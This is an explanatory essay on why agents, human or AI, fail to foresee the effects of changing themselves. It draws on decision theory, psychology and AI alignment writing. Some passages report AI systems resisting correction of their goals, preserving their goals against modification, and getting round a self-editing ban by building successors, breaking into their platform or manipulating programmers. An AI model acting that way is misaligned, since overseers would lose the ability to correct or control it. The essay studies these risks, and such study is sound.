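# Unforeseen consequences of deliberate self-modification in minds and AI systems

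## What is deliberate self-modification, and what makes a consequence unforeseen?

Deliberate self-modification is a change that an agent chooses to make to its own goals, abilities, knowledge or way of deciding. The agent may be a person who takes a drug to concentrate, or an AI system that rewrites its own instructions. Philosophers, psychologists, decision theorists and AI researchers have all written about such changes and run into the same difficulty, which is that the agent has to predict the effects of the change using the mind it is about to change.

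Self-modification is deliberate only if the agent chooses it, which rules out changes caused by a head injury or by growing up. Ordinary learning is harder to classify. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines self-modification as a change to the agent's policy, the rule that takes everything the agent has done and seen so far and returns its next action. A program that learns from experience by a fixed method keeps the same policy, however much its habits change. It modifies itself only when one of its actions replaces that policy. On that definition, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has also modified itself, but not deliberately. The distinction is less clear for people, since no one can write down a person's policy, but the intention usually settles it. Someone who enters therapy to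 stop flying into rages is modifying herself, unlike someone who mellows with age.

### The forms it takes

People change themselves with drugs, surgery and training. A student takes a stimulant before an exam, a patient agrees to electrodes in the brain to stop a tremor, and a monk meditates for years to control his attention. These methods are all imprecise. Everitt and colleagues remark that humans can in principle alter the circuitry of their own brains, but have the technology and knowledge only for crude modifications.

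An AI system offers more places to intervene. Most current AI agents have a language model at the core, a large network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights, which training sets. Around the model sits ordinary software. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write the whole arrangement at time $t$ as

$$A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t), \qquad \Sigma_t = (p_t, m_t, \mathcal{T}_t, g_t)$$

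where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the surrounding software, which they call the scaffold. The scaffold consists of the prompts $p$, the memory $m$, the tools $\mathcal{T}$ that the model can call on, and the control logic $g$, which covers such things as scheduling and safety constraints. A self-modification alters at least one of these components, and the alteration lasts beyond the task at hand. Working notes that the system discards when it finishes a job do not count.

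The most relevant prompt here is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads before each conversation. An agent with permission to edit that text can change its own conduct by writing a sentence. Changing the weights usually takes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. The model contributes indirectly, by writing the examples, grading answers, or generating records of its attempts at a task, and a separate procedure then adjusts the weights to fit. Ren and colleagues describe edits to the scaffold as faster and easier to undo, and changes to the weights as slower, more expensive and broader in their effects. The results of fine-tuning are also harder to foresee, because an agent can read the changes it makes to its prompt but must wait to see what its chosen training examples do to the model.

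An agent can also build another agent instead of changing itself. The *successor* is the agent that exists after the modification, whether the change edits the old agent in place or produces a new one. Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes options for a system that cannot access its own code. It could build a new agent with the code it prefers, break into the platform it runs on, or manipulate its programmers into making the change. A ban on self-editing, taken literally, would therefore still permit much of this behaviour.

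These AI forms are at different stages. Programs that rewrite parts of themselves go back decades. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO modified its own rules of thumb, though it relied on its user to prune the unproductive ones. Ren and colleagues now describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Successor-building is further from autonomy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that the company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj, who reported these figures in *AI is now building AI*, adds that Claude did not yet operate fully autonomously in any area the company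 measured.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, followed in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), one of its conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Based on what is public, Claude's part in building the next Claude is self-modification only in a weak sense, with the model doing a growing share of the work under human supervision.

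### Three ways for a forecast to fail

Suppose an agent spends its days answering requests for help, and every noise or stray message breaks its concentration. The agent could be a person with a prescription or an AI system that can edit its own system prompt. It decides to make itself less distractible. Before acting, it writes down two things the change may affect, its speed and its errors at work. It expects to work about a third faster and make fewer careless slips, with some risk of typing mistakes from haste.

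The agent makes the change and works 10% faster. It had listed speed as an effect but got the amount wrong.

Some weeks later, a client sends corrected figures while the agent is halfway through a report, and the agent finishes the report using the old ones. It had never made that kind of mistake before, because something had always prompted it to check whether anything had changed. The agent had listed errors as a possible consequence, but it had pictured typing mistakes and did not expect this one.

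Then a colleague asks for help with a form and mentions that she needs it because her father has just died. The agent sends back the form, correctly filled in. Before the edit, it would have stopped, because distress in someone's words used to interrupt it just as a slammed door did. The edit that stopped the door from interrupting it also stopped distress from doing so. The agent's list included nothing about how it treats people, so it never estimated the size or probability of this effect. The failure here is an unlisted category, a kind of effect the agent didn't consider. Decision theorists use a related term, *unawareness*, for the state of an agent that assigns no probability to a possibility because it has not conceived of it.

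These failures need to be kept apart because they respond to different precautions. An agent that misjudged the size of an effect could have measured it by trying the change for a day and timing itself. Unexpected events are harder to deal with, but an agent that knows work goes wrong in ways nobody pictured can set aside some probability for "another sort of error" and ask someone to check its output. Both precautions are nearly useless when the agent has left a whole category of consequence off its list. It would run its one-day trial, time itself, count its mistakes and conclude that all was well, because it tests only for the categories it considered in its forecasts.

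The boundary between an unexpected event and an unlisted category seems to depend on how broadly the agent words its headings. Had it written "my conduct" instead of "errors at work", the bereaved colleague would have fallen under a listed heading. The classification is therefore relative to a particular agent's deliberation. It is still useful, because a heading matters only if it led the agent to look where the effect turned up. The heading "anything else" covers every possible effect but leaves the agent no better prepared for any of them.

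An unforeseen consequence also need not be unforeseeable. The agent's colleagues could probably have predicted the loss, and perhaps the agent could have too, if someone had asked it what besides noise interrupts it. But the loss was not an *accessible consequence*, an effect that the agent's ordinary search turns up with little effort. Unforeseen effects can also be good. The same edit might have cured the agent of a habit of worrying that it had never thought of as a distraction.

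### Why the change matters to the agent itself

The changed agent works a little faster and is no longer bothered by its colleagues' troubles, so it may see nothing wrong with the change. The standard explanation of why it should have cared beforehand comes from *The basic AI drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification.

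Omohundro states the argument in terms of a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent uses to rank its options. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. The argument in Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture, goes roughly as follows. An agent picks actions by what they will do for its goals. One available action is to change itself, which affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help it from then on. But if the change also shifts the agent's goals, its future self will permanently work for something else, which is a terrible result by its current goals. His example is an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them, so that it works against what it used to want.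 An agent that can foresee this has reason to keep its goals as they are. It also has reason to study itself closely before changing anything, so it needs a good *self-model*, a representation of how it works and what it would do.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, which he treats as odd cases. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by giving the agent utility for every moment that the stored function reads zero. The function might take up so much storage that the agent gains by deleting portions it expects never to use. Or the agent might deter an enemy by giving itself a real desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and letting the enemy see that desire.

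Part of Omohundro's case is that agents will come to have explicit utility functions, because an agent without consistent preferences is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. That is a reason for consistency, but it doesn't show that people or language models have a utility function stored somewhere. The theorem he relies on implies only that a rational agent behaves *as if* it had one. The goal-preservation step applies more widely, because it requires only an agent that cares how things go in the future and can see that its later self will act on different concerns. The distractible agent, which did care about its colleagues, meets these conditions.

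Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds only under conditions. In their model every action has two parts: something the agent does to the world, and a choice of the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that it will run next. Slightly simplified, an agent that overlooks the second part values an action as

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\right]$$

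while an agent that takes it into account uses

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the score that the agent's present utility function gives to the next step, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, and $V$ is the expected value of everything after that. The two formulas differ only in the superscript on $V$, which is the policy the agent expects to be following. The ignorant agent assumes that it will carry on as before whatever it does to itself, so every self-modification gets the same score and the agent may adopt a ruinous one by accident. If the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function. A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to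 install a function that gives everything the maximum score.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this good news, which is that a realistic agent whose designers gave it the wrong goals will resist their attempts to correct those goals. For the question of foresight, though, the more important limitation is that the agent in the model selects its next policy directly, so it knows which policy it will get. A person selects a dose, and a language model selects a line of a prompt or a batch of examples, so they have to predict what policy will result. Everitt and colleagues say they assumed that the agent knew the self-modifying consequences of its actions, and they name relaxing that assumption as an important next step.

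Without the assumption, an agent can have every reason to keep its goals and still approve a change that loses them, because its self-model is faulty. The distractible agent would have refused the edit if it had seen the drawback, but its own estimates gave it no reason to refuse.

### How self-modification differs from other gambles

People take many risks whose effects they can't foresee, but someone who modifies herself may also lose the knowledge and standards she would use to assess those effects. By contrast, an engineer who misjudges how a bridge will behave in high wind can inspect the swaying bridge with the same knowledge and standards she had when she designed it.

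An agent that modifies itself changes the same mind that predicts the effects. It bases its prediction on its self-model, which is part of that mind and is incomplete. The distractible agent thought of its distractibility as a fault that wasted its time, so its list of effects left out whatever else distractibility did, and nothing in the list showed the omission. The altered mind then predicts the effects of the next change, which matters a good deal for a system that modifies itself repeatedly.

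Self-modification also changes the agent that later judges the result. If an edit causes a loss and removes the agent's ability to notice that kind of loss, the agent may sincerely report six months later that it works faster and has had few complaints. Its satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the change went well, regardless of whether its old or new standards should be used to judge the change.

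Both features come in degrees. Emigration, parenthood and twenty years in a profession also alter a person's judgement, and when a pill wears off by evening, the person can judge its effects by their old standards again. An AI system, unlike a person, can be run alongside its earlier self. An engineer can save the old weights and prompt, run the old version beside the new one, and have it grade the new one's behaviour by the old standards. But the old version, left to itself, would grade the new one on speed and errors at work, so the comparison could still miss effects that nobody thought to check.

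## Why does an agent see only the consequences that come easily to mind?

The distractible agent already knew enough to foresee its loss, but that knowledge didn't come to mind while it was deciding. A plausible explanation is that the agent decides in four steps and can leave out effects at each one: it names the change, looks for effects, stops looking, and compares totals.

The agent describes the change in a short phrase, such as "become less distractible", which leaves out nearly everything about the mechanism that will change. This phrase brings to mind slammed doors, but not the corrected figures or the colleague's grief that the agent may also stop noticing.

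The agent then uses the phrase as a cue to search its memory for effects. It finds whatever it has often encountered alongside those words, such as noise, lost hours and careless mistakes. These associations are a decent guide to what matters in familiar choices, but a poor one to what else a mental mechanism does, especially if it works so smoothly that nobody has had reason to talk about it.

An agent listing the consequences of changing itself gets no signal when the list is complete, so it stops when no new ones come to mind. But ideas come in clusters, and the agent can exhaust one cluster without considering the others. For example, it may run out of thoughts about how the change would affect its productivity and feel finished before it has considered its friendships.

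Finally, the agent adds up the effects on its list and compares the total with the total for staying as it is. An effect left out at an earlier step adds nothing to the sum, just as if the agent had examined it and found it to be zero, so careful arithmetic can't correct the omission.

Psychologists have tested parts of this account, mostly on people predicting their future feelings or tastes, so applying it to deliberate self-modification is partly an inference.

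### What the phrase "change sex" leaves out

In *Changing Emotions*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) tried to list everything that "changing sex" would involve. He was responding to a man on a mailing list who had talked about creating a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. Yudkowsky objected that people have no switch marked M or F, and that changing sex is far easier to say than to do.

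Yudkowsky begins with a man who wants a female body for a week but wants to keep his own mind. Even this requires changes to his reflexes, his skills, and his brain's maps of the body and its movements. A master of martial arts would need perhaps another year of practice unless someone rewrote his skills. If the man also wants a female brain, billions of neurons have to change, and he has to learn new habits of thought because he has only ever operated the old brain. His memories are a further problem. Yudkowsky describes a memory as a recorded pattern of activity in circuits, and those circuits would no longer exist in their old form, so the changed person might find her own past alien. He tentatively suggests a brain that can run both sets of circuits, which no human has ever had. The wish seemed to require only a switch between two ordinary human designs, but this solution requires a third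 design unlike either.

The commenter adept42, a trans woman, objected that the essay takes gendered behaviour to be wired into the brain at birth. She argued that observers only see such behaviour in a social setting, so they should presume it has a social origin until biologists show otherwise, case by case. Yudkowsky replied that experiments have definitely established some inborn sex differences. He added that if brains had no sex, people whose brains and bodies don't match could simply construct a gender to fit their bodies and would not suffer as they do. Another commenter, Z. M. Davis, argued that neither side bears a burden of proof and that each question should be settled on the evidence.

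If adept42 is right, fewer of the changes hidden in the phrase are to inborn circuits, and more are to upbringing and how other people treat you. Yudkowsky's list already includes some of this, since he notes that the changed person would never have been a little girl or gone through high school as one. So the objection weakens the essay's biological claims more than its argument about short phrases. It also shows a limit of unpacking a phrase, since a person will mainly find the changes his own theory says are there.

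Readers who had changed their own bodies supplied some evidence. One transgender commenter began hormone treatment in early winter and found in late spring that they had to concentrate while running to avoid falling over. Their inner sense of their body lagged behind its actual shape for about a year, and once it caught up, they could no longer remember what the old body had felt like. This fits Yudkowsky's predictions about skills and memories. Another commenter who was taking hormones thought the first thing anyone would notice is that everything smells different, which also changes what foods they enjoy. Yudkowsky's list doesn't include smell, although he was deliberately looking for effects that other people overlook.

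These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, and they describe partial changes. Some are also reassuring. One man who went without replacement hormones for a while after castration did not feel that he had become a different person. The runner's problems with gait and body sense both went away on their own. Another commenter, Doug S., suggested that letting the brain adapt to a new body through its natural plasticity might be close enough to what people want when they make this wish. An agent can therefore overlook an effect without suffering for it, if the rest of its mind adapts.

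### Merton's five causes

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why people's actions have results they did not anticipate.

One cause of unforeseen consequences is ignorance, which in Merton's account is often reasonable. Learning takes time and energy that people need for other things, so they act before they know everything relevant. Another cause is error, as when someone assumes that what worked before will work again, or attends to only one side of a situation. A third, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the intended result so much that one doesn't consider what else the action will do. People may also ignore consequences because their basic values require the action regardless of what follows. Lastly, a public prediction can fail because it changes the behaviour of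 those who hear it.

The distractible agent is mostly a case of the third cause, since its desire for speed determined where it looked. The last cause sometimes helps self-modifiers, but only with effects they have thought of. For example, a woman who predicts that a drug will make her curt may take extra care to be polite, and so prove herself wrong.

### Predicting feelings

The closest experimental evidence on the search step comes from research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings. People tend to overestimate how long their reactions to an event will last, which the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists as the durability bias. *Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people make this mistake partly because they focus too much on the event. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) defined focalism as overestimating how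 much we will think about the event and underestimating how much other events will influence our thoughts and feelings.

In the first of the studies from 2000, some participants filled in a questionnaire about how much time they would spend on various daily activities. They then predicted how they would feel about a future event, and their predictions were less extreme than those of participants who had not filled it in. The questionnaire only made them think about their ordinary days, without giving them any outside information about the event or their own lives. This is good evidence that people can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it because nothing prompts them to retrieve it.

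This evidence applies imperfectly to self-modification, since the participants were forecasting their feelings about an event, not the effects of altering a mind. They also gave too much weight to a listed effect rather than overlooking one. But the same narrow attention could cause both mistakes. Someone who wants a better memory may imagine recalling names at parties, overestimate how much of her week that will improve, and never consider what it would be like to remember every insult.

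Feelings can distort the comparison of totals too. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied why people often judge that a technology with high benefits has low risks, and the reverse, though the two need not be related that way in reality. The pattern grew stronger when participants had to judge quickly. In a second experiment, participants received information about only the risk or only the benefit of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though they had read nothing about it. Finucane and colleagues concluded that people derive both judgements from an overall feeling of liking or dislike, and called this the affect heuristic.

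An attractive name for a self-change could work in the same way, since people who like the sound of "more focused" can go by that feeling instead of estimating the harms. However, the experimenters asked about risk explicitly, so their results show that people misjudge the size of an effect they are already considering. The results leave open whether liking an option also keeps people from thinking of whole categories of harm.

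### Predicting one's future self

A person who chooses to change one trait also has to predict what the rest of her will be like, and the easiest prediction is that it will stay the same. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) claimed that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the first study, 7,519 adults described their present personality on a ten-item questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the predictions of people of a given age with the recollections of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. The older group recalled more change than the younger group predicted.

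They found the same gap for core values, with 2,717 participants, and for preferences such as favourite food, music and best friend, with 7,130. In a last study of 170 people, some participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others would pay an average of only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier play in the coming week.

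Quoidbach and colleagues say they can't determine the cause from their data, but they offer two explanations. One, which is close to the retrieval account, is that constructing a new future self is harder than reconstructing a past one, and people may take the difficulty of imagining a change as a sign that it is unlikely. The other is that people think well of themselves as they are and would rather not consider being different.

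The measurement is the weak point, because nobody followed the same people for ten years to compare their predictions with what happened. Jarrett (2013) complained about this in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, noting that the older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out using MIDUS, an American survey that had measured the personality of 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. The correlation between earlier and later scores, which is higher when people change less, was 0.52 for the actual change in MIDUS, 0.51 for the change that Quoidbach's participants recalled, and 0.65 for the change that they predicted. This suggests that participants recalled about the right amount of change and predicted too little, though MIDUS used a different questionnaire.

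Jarrett reported another objection that is harder to answer. Suppose you expect to become either more outgoing or shyer, but don't know which. Your best single prediction is your present score, even if you are certain that you will change. Good forecasts of an uncertain quantity always vary less than the quantity itself, so a gap between 0.52 and 0.65 does not by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, which allows the answer "a lot, but I don't know how". They still found a gap, but that study also relied on memory. Jarrett also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people know whether their old favourite band went on to make bad albums.

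Later researchers compared forecasts with outcomes directly, and they still disagreed. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three waves of MIDUS, in which 2,390 people had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. Average satisfaction hardly changed, although younger people had expected it to rise and older people had expected it to fall. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were accurate (37.7 per cent) or expected too much change (26.4 per cent), but more people expected too little change (35.9 per cent) than too much.

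Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that a stable average can conceal large individual changes, because rises and falls cancel out. They measured the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, in 3,909 people, and found that it exceeded the predicted change by an average of 0.15 points, a small gap on a scale of 0 to 10. But the objection about unknown direction applies to this method. Someone who is equally likely to move up or down a point should predict no change, and the method then counts her as having underestimated how much she would change.

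The illusion is therefore less secure as a claim about faulty reasoning than its fame suggests. Some forecasts of stability are probably correct. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality* reports experiments in which adults aged 18 to 40 expected no change in their openness or extraversion over ten years, and compares this with a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of real change. By contrast, in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people. The participants ranked the characteristics fairly well overall, but they underestimated change in all five major personality traits relative to characteristics such as health and income. However, they were estimating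 average change in the population rather than forecasting change in their own lives.

The dispute over whether the forecast is irrational matters less to someone planning a self-change than how she uses the forecast. "No change on balance" may be a fair best guess about the rest of her personality, but she makes a mistake if she treats it as certain and leaves the rest of her personality off her list of possible consequences.

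### Would an AI search any better?

An AI system could avoid some of these habits, but it would still have to stop searching for consequences at some point. The effect of changing one part of a mind may depend on the states of many other parts at once. If an agent has 300 parts and alters one, the remaining 299 form $2^{299}$ possible groups, or about $10^{90}$, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer can check them all individually. An agent whose parts interact only in pairs has 299 cases to check, so good design can make the problem much smaller. But the agent must rely on its self-model to know that its parts interact only in pairs.

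An agent can be rational to stop looking for consequences early. A sensible agent keeps looking as long as it expects the next discovery to be worth more than the effort of finding it. It probably bases that expectation on what it has found recently. If its last twenty discoveries were all trivial effects on office work, it has reason to stop, even though it will miss any large effect in a category it hasn't considered.

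Several of the human biases, by contrast, depend on features that an AI may lack. An agent without feelings that guide its judgement has no affect heuristic. It also doesn't need a flattering view of its present character, one of the suggested causes of the end of history illusion. A program can record which headings it has searched and ignore how easily it found the items. It can also work through a checklist of ten thousand situations and give the last as much attention as the first. This should help against focalism, though the checklist contains only what its author thought of.

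Language models are a less clear case. They learned from text that people wrote, and people tend to mention distractibility alongside lost time and unfinished work. A model that relies on those associations may well list the same consequences a person would and miss the same ones. It may also produce a longer list if asked, but the length of the list would not show whether the model has better access to its own workings than a person does.

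### Choosing the best-looking of ten changes

So far the agent has considered a single change, but agents usually choose among several. This makes overlooked drawbacks more important, even if the agent's estimates are correct on average.

Suppose an agent considers ten modifications. Each has a true value $v$, relative to making no change, but the agent estimates it with an error $e$, so its apparent value is $x = v + e$. Assume the true values and errors are all independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent is therefore as likely to underestimate any one modification as to overestimate it.

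The apparent values have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, because the two sources of variation add up. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54. The modification that looks best therefore has an average apparent value of

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{best}}] \approx \sqrt{2} \times 1.54 \approx 2.18$$

Since true values and errors vary equally, half of any apparent value is on average real and half is error:

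$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[v_{\text{best}}] \approx 1.09$$

The agent expects 2.18 and gets 1.09. Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picked the highest, and a high estimate is partly a sign of an upward error. The chance that the agent overrated a modification is one in two for one picked at random, but ten in eleven for the one that looks best.

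Omissions are one source of these errors. Overlooking a cost makes a modification look better than it is by the size of that cost, and overlooking a benefit makes it look worse. Because the agent chooses modifications that look good, it tends to adopt those whose costs it has overlooked. It tends to reject those whose benefits it has overlooked, so it never finds out what it missed.

Picking the best-looking candidate is still better than picking at random, since it yields 1.09 on average and a random pick yields zero. Having more candidates increases both the actual gain and the amount by which it falls short of what the agent expected. With a hundred candidates instead of ten, the best-looking one appears worth about 3.55 and is worth about 1.77. An agent with a poorer self-model expects more from changing itself and gets less. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the agent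 has ten candidates, the best-looking one appears worth about 3.44 and is worth only 0.69.

These figures assume that omissions of costs and benefits balance out before the agent chooses, which may well be false for self-changes. People generally name a change after its intended benefit, so the agent thinks of benefits first and overestimates changes on average, even before it picks one. The errors may also not be independent. If the agent forgets about friendship every time it evaluates a change, and each of the ten changes would damage its friendships equally, the omission doesn't affect which change it picks, but it makes all ten look better compared with staying the same.

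An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for the curse by scaling down its estimates, by half in the first example. But its record of past errors includes only those it noticed, so it may correct too little. It could instead ask someone who took no part in the choice to evaluate the chosen option. If that person's errors are independent of the agent's and average zero, the new estimate will average 1.09, which is correct. If the agent just rechecks its own list, it will probably leave out the same drawbacks and get an estimate close to 2.18.

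## When do effects nobody listed outweigh the ones that were weighed?

The average gain from picking the best-looking of ten changes rested on the assumption that omitted costs and benefits balance out. If they don't, a change that looks like an improvement can be a loss. A simple argument suggests that this should worry anyone planning to modify themselves. The agent's list of effects is incomplete, and the missing effects can be as large as the listed ones and do not cancel out, so the total of the listed effects is a poor guide to the change's overall effect.

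The premises hold for some changes and not for others. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because a total of the listed effects can be a poor predictor of what will happen and still be the best available basis for deciding what to do.

### Testing the premises

Every list of consequences is incomplete, even for a decision as simple as buying a lamp, but this does no harm if the missing items don't matter to the decision. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, describes planning as an attempt to account for the ways the world might be in as much detail as is relevant to one's purposes. An argument from unlisted effects therefore needs the premise that the list omits something relevant. Whether it does depends on the particular change and on how the agent searched for consequences.

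Moral philosophers have discussed whether the unlisted effects of actions in general can be large. J. J. C. Smart thought that remote consequences usually die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this in *Cluelessness* (2016) with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. Helping slightly changes the timing of the rest of their journeys home, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, and that person's whole life is among the effects of helping the old lady.

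A self-modification can have large effects without a long chain of causes, because the altered mechanism affects every later decision that relies on it. But some mechanisms do only one job. Learning to touch-type, for example, is unlikely to affect a person's friendships. And when millions of people have already made the same change, as with drinking coffee, someone has probably noticed any very large effect. Unlisted effects are therefore most likely to outweigh the ones that were weighed when the kind of change is new and the mechanism has many uses.

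It is tempting to reply that many small unlisted effects, some good and some bad, will add up to roughly nothing. Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. Suppose a change has $n$ unlisted effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The average distance of their sum $S_n$ from zero is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}|S_n| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

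A hundred such effects mostly cancel out, leaving a sum about 8 away from zero. That is still larger than a listed gain of 5, and it turns the gain into a net loss about 31 per cent of the time. With 10,000 effects, the figure is 48 per cent. Greaves concludes that a comparison of two acts based only on foreseeable effects still holds in only about half of cases once all the other effects are added.

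The effects of a self-change probably cancel out even less, because they all come from the same altered mechanism, as both of the distractible agent's lapses did. If a hundred effects each have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their sum is 10 when they are uncorrelated, but about 33 when each pair has a correlation of only 0.1.

### Two meanings of "outweigh"

Suppose a self-change has a listed gain of 10, compared with making no change. There is also a 10 per cent chance of an unlisted loss of 200. The expected value of the change is then

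$$10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -10$$

If there is also a 10 per cent chance of an unlisted gain of 200, and the gain and the loss cannot both occur, the expected value returns to 10. But the possible results are far more spread out than the agent thinks.

| Unlisted effects | Possible results | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Loss only | 10 (90%), −190 (10%) | −10 | 60 |
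| Loss or gain | −190 (10%), 10 (80%), 210 (10%) | 10 | 89 |

Unlisted effects can therefore dominate the spread without changing the expected value at all. Large effects are enough to widen the spread, but they shift the expected value only if they lean in one direction. If the loss has probability $p$ and the gain has probability $q$, the expected value is

$$10 + 200(q - p)$$

which turns negative once the loss is more than five percentage points likelier than the gain. When the unlisted effects are twenty times as large as the listed one, a small lean decides the matter.

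If the numbers measure hours saved, a cautious agent can reasonably prefer a certain 10 to a gamble that averages 10 because of the spread alone. If they come from the agent's utility function, they already include any dislike of risk, so it should be indifferent between the two.

But only an outsider could have written this table, because the agent can't assign 10 per cent to a loss it hasn't thought of.

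### Why expected utility has no place for the unconceived

The standard theory sums over states, the ways the world might turn out to be, so the expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a(s))$$

where $a(s)$ is the outcome of the act in state $s$ and $u$ is the utility function. The probabilities of the states must add up to 1. An agent that has thought of four states divides all its probability among those four, which leaves none for a fifth.

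Learning doesn't fix this. On learning that $A$ is true, a Bayesian agent changes its probability for any other proposition $B$ to

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \,\&\, B)}{P(A)}$$

This rule removes the states in which $A$ is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so the set of possibilities can only shrink. The economists Karni and Vierø (2010) object in *Reverse Bayesianism* that real discoveries often enlarge it. Columbus presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or sink, but he could not have considered discovering a new continent.

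Karni and Vierø build the states from acts and consequences, so discovering a new act or consequence adds states. Suppose the distractible agent has two acts, editing itself and not editing itself, and two consequences, good work and poor work. A state fixes one consequence for each act, so there are $2^2 = 4$ states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, such as good work by someone who no longer notices grief, there are $3^2 = 9$ states, and its old probabilities cover only four of them. If it instead discovers a third act, such as an edit that exempts human voices, there are $2^3 = 8$ states, because each old state splits in two.

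The model also covers people who know of an act and a consequence but not of the link between them. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from patients, but the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. In the model, states containing such a link start with probability zero, which ordinary Bayesian updating can't raise.

The distractible agent's mistake is closest to the doctors'. It knew that people can be cold to their colleagues, so it wasn't strictly unaware of the possibility, but it never connected coldness with the edit. Its sum is wrong by the same amount as if it had lacked the concept altogether. The mistake may be easier to correct, though, because a question can remind the agent of a forgotten link but can't easily supply a concept it lacks.

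### Adding a row for "something else"

One repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, a term from the philosopher Abner Shimony (1970), which covers every possibility that the agent has not listed. If the catch-all has probability $c$ and average value $V_C$, and the listed possibilities have average value $V_L$, the change is worth

$$(1-c)V_L + cV_C$$

If making no change is worth zero, the change is worthwhile only when

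$$V_C > -\frac{1-c}{c}\,V_L$$

If the listed gain is 10, the threshold is −90 when the catch-all has a probability of 10 per cent and −990 when it has a probability of 1 per cent. In the first case, the agent can ask whether the average surprise would be worse than −90 before it has discovered any unlisted effects. That may be easier to answer than what the surprise would be.

Many philosophers doubt that the agent can put numbers into this formula. Wesley Salmon called the probability of the catch-all utterly intractable, because a hypothesis with no content has no clear relation to the evidence. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that one can have evidence about a possibility without being able to describe it. In her example, someone who has heard only of novels and poetry receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature, and so has good reason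 to think the book is neither. She adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess. A layperson may be no better at judging two named theories of physics than at judging "some other theory".

Steele and Stefánsson raise a different difficulty in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). A catch-all such as "everything else" seems to mean the complete set of possibilities minus the listed ones, and an agent with limited awareness has no access to the complete set. They accept that an agent may use a catch-all, but they don't think rationality requires one.

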